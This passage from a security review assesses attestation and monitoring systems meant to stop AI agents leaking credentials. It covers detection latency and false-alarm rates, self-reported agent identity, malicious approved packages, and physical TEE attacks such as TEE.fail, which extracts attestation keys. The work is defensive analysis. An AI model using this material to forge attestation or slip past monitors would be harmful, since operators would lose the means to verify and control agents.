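The researchers ran four attacks on a real machine, three times each. The system detected all of them, in a median of about half a second because each attack began halfway through a one-second interval. By then, the attacks had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A cloud key and its secret fit into 519 bytes, so the system could detect the theft of a key but not necessarily prevent it.

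Larger tests used a controlled simulation. One of the four attacks was detectable there only with an optional list of known attack patterns, which is off by default. The system raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions. If those actions were independent, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. That would be far too high for an agent that opens thousands of files, so the system needs a much longer trial on ordinary work.

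### Agents from other organisations

A company that receives a request from another company's agent knows even less about what software that agent is running. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that each organisation issue its agents with certificates and with identity tokens that record the approved model, tools and standing instructions. An agent would send a signed report of its current setup with every request, and the recipient would compare the report with the token.

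The machine running the agent produces the report itself, without hardware attestation. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised machine could report the approved values. The check can detect an employee who has changed the model on an otherwise uncompromised machine, but not an attacker who controls the machine.

The researchers tested the idea on 14 kinds of attack in a single-process simulation. Turning on all the defences raised the share of attempts stopped from 43% to 84%. For three of the attacks, the researchers inferred some values instead of measuring them. Across the other 11, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Much of the gain came from identity and permission checks. The attestation check stopped every attempt to swap the model, replace a tool or change the agent's instructions.

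The simulation checked the agent that received each request, not the agent that sent it. The check on the sender is the most novel part of the proposal, but it exists only in a separate software package that the attack tests did not cover. The simulated check also identified a tool by its module and function names, so an altered library that kept those names would probably have passed.

| System | What it measures | Who or what the user must trust | How far it was built |
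|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Hash of the router's relay software | The TEE's maker, the relay's code and the model provider | Working router on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves |
| Bodea and colleagues | Hashes of the platform, agent, model, rules, input and result | AMD and Nvidia hardware, and Omega's own software | Prototype on real hardware, without privilege levels or trusted boot |
| Rhodes and Kang | Signed records of actions | The gateway, the recorder and the effector's control of credentials | Prototype on one machine |
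| Li and colleagues | Files, programs, connections and data volumes | The kernel, collector, verifier and job scheduler | Built and tested on one machine, with larger tests simulated |
| Nguyen and Husain | Model, tools and standing instructions | The machine running the agent and each organisation's certificate authority | Simulated in one process |

### When the approved software is malicious

The main objection to attestation is that it identifies software without showing that the software is harmless. Suppose a company built an agent on the evening of 17 November 2026, while a false release of Microsoft's agent-framework containing a credential stealer was on PyPI, and the build fetched the newest version. The agent works in testing, so the company adds the image's hash to its approved list. From then on, the signed statements are genuine and every check passes, so the verifier releases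 the company's credentials to an enclave where the stealer is running.

None of the designers claims that attestation alone would prevent this. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves properly once Omega has checked its hash. Their design could still limit the damage, because its agents have no direct access to the network and the stealer would have to get its upload past Omega's rules. Attestation would also help after somebody discovered the false release, because the company could remove the hash from its list and every machine running that image would fail its next check.

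A hash also describes software only as it was when the machine loaded it. It doesn't cover a package that an agent installs partway through a job, or code that an attacker runs in the enclave's memory by exploiting a flaw. Xie and colleagues' verifier checks the enclave only at the start of a session.

#### Rebuilding and reading the code

The usual reply is that clients should approve a hash only if they know what produced it. In a reproducible build, the same source code and build instructions always produce an identical image. The operator of Xie and colleagues' router publishes both and enters a signed record of them in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. A client, or the client's coding agent, reads the source, rebuilds the image and compares the hashes. The log prevents the operator from giving one client a special version without leaving a public trace.

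This would have worked better against some of the altered packages than others. The false releases of agent-framework did not match Microsoft's public source, so an image built from that source would have had a different hash. But if the build instructions had fetched one of the false releases from PyPI, rebuilding would have reproduced the malware exactly. A rebuild of postmark-mcp would also have matched, and only someone reading the code could have found the malicious line.

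The reply therefore depends on people or programs reading the code, which is practical only if there isn't much of it. By a broader count than the one that gave 851 lines, Xie and colleagues' relay has 1,236, against 10,434 for the most similar open-source router. To test whether an audit would work, they planted ten faults in the relay and asked two coding agents to look for them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. With only ten faults, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 74%, since

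0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The researchers also didn't try to disguise the faults, whereas a malicious author would. One of the two faults Codex missed concerned the address to which the relay sends requests, which is what a thief would want to change.

Besides the 851 lines, the enclave contains a toolkit and a base system, and a malicious change to either could be as harmful as one in the relay. Xie and colleagues pin the versions of these shared parts and expect the wider community to audit them once for everybody.

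Because the relay is kept small, it cannot convert between providers' formats, and that conversion is a main reason for using a router. Every change to the relay requires another audit and a new approved hash, and clients who don't rebuild it themselves have to trust someone else's signature.

This overhead seems reasonable for a relay but would be much harder to manage for a complete agent, which may depend on dozens of frequently updated packages. It is probably more practical to attest the small components that hold credentials or enforce spending limits, and to design them on the assumption that the agent may be compromised. Rhodes and Kang's separate effector would fit this approach well.

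### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Hardware attestation is also reliable only if nobody can read a TEE's memory or extract its signing keys. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that did this with a small device fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts it at $50 to $1,000 for the first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM.

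| Attack | Systems affected | What it broke | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Secrecy of some protected data | Physical access to the server |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory | Physical access to the server |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Secrecy of cryptographic keys, including some attestation keys | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel |

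WireTap only reads memory, while Battering RAM can also change it, according to Intel (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, says the device cost less than 50 euros. The attack works despite the fixes Intel and AMD introduced after BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same team.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for attestation. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes about three minutes. The researchers wrote on their website, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that they had extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases "from fully updated machines in trusted status". They also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which let AI workloads run without a TEE.

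Somebody with such a key could sign a statement that approved software was running in an enclave when it was running on an ordinary computer. They could take the key from a server they owned, without going near the victim's. In Xie and colleagues' formal model, the proofs failed for all five properties when the attacker could obtain a signed statement for the approved software, as they had without the connection key.

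#### The vendors' replies

AMD does not plan to provide mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SC Media reports that Intel does not plan any either. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel pointed out that both attacks assume direct access to the hardware.

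The vendors have always excluded physical attacks from what these products promise. But many customers use a TEE so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the server, and that company often has physical access to it. The products therefore don't promise protection against physical attacks by one of the parties a customer may worry about most.

How much this matters depends on who physically controls the machine. The operator of Xie and colleagues' router rents a server from Amazon, so this kind of attack would require access to Amazon's data centre. A stranger who ran a similar router on their own Intel or AMD server could carry out the attack at leisure, so a signed statement from that server would be much weaker evidence. Clients therefore need to know who physically controls a machine as well as what software it reports running.

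Omega's prototype relies on AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's attestation, both of which TEE.fail undermined. Bodea and colleagues published the design in December 2025, after that attack, and explicitly excluded physical attacks and side channels from the threats it addresses. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used a different method to leak cryptographic keys and user passwords from systems protected by SEV-SNP.

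The three physical attacks are of little use to the thieves behind the infostealers and false packages described earlier, who work over the internet and cannot fit a device inside a server. A company worried mainly about these thieves has less reason to give up on TEEs than one that distrusts its hosting provider.
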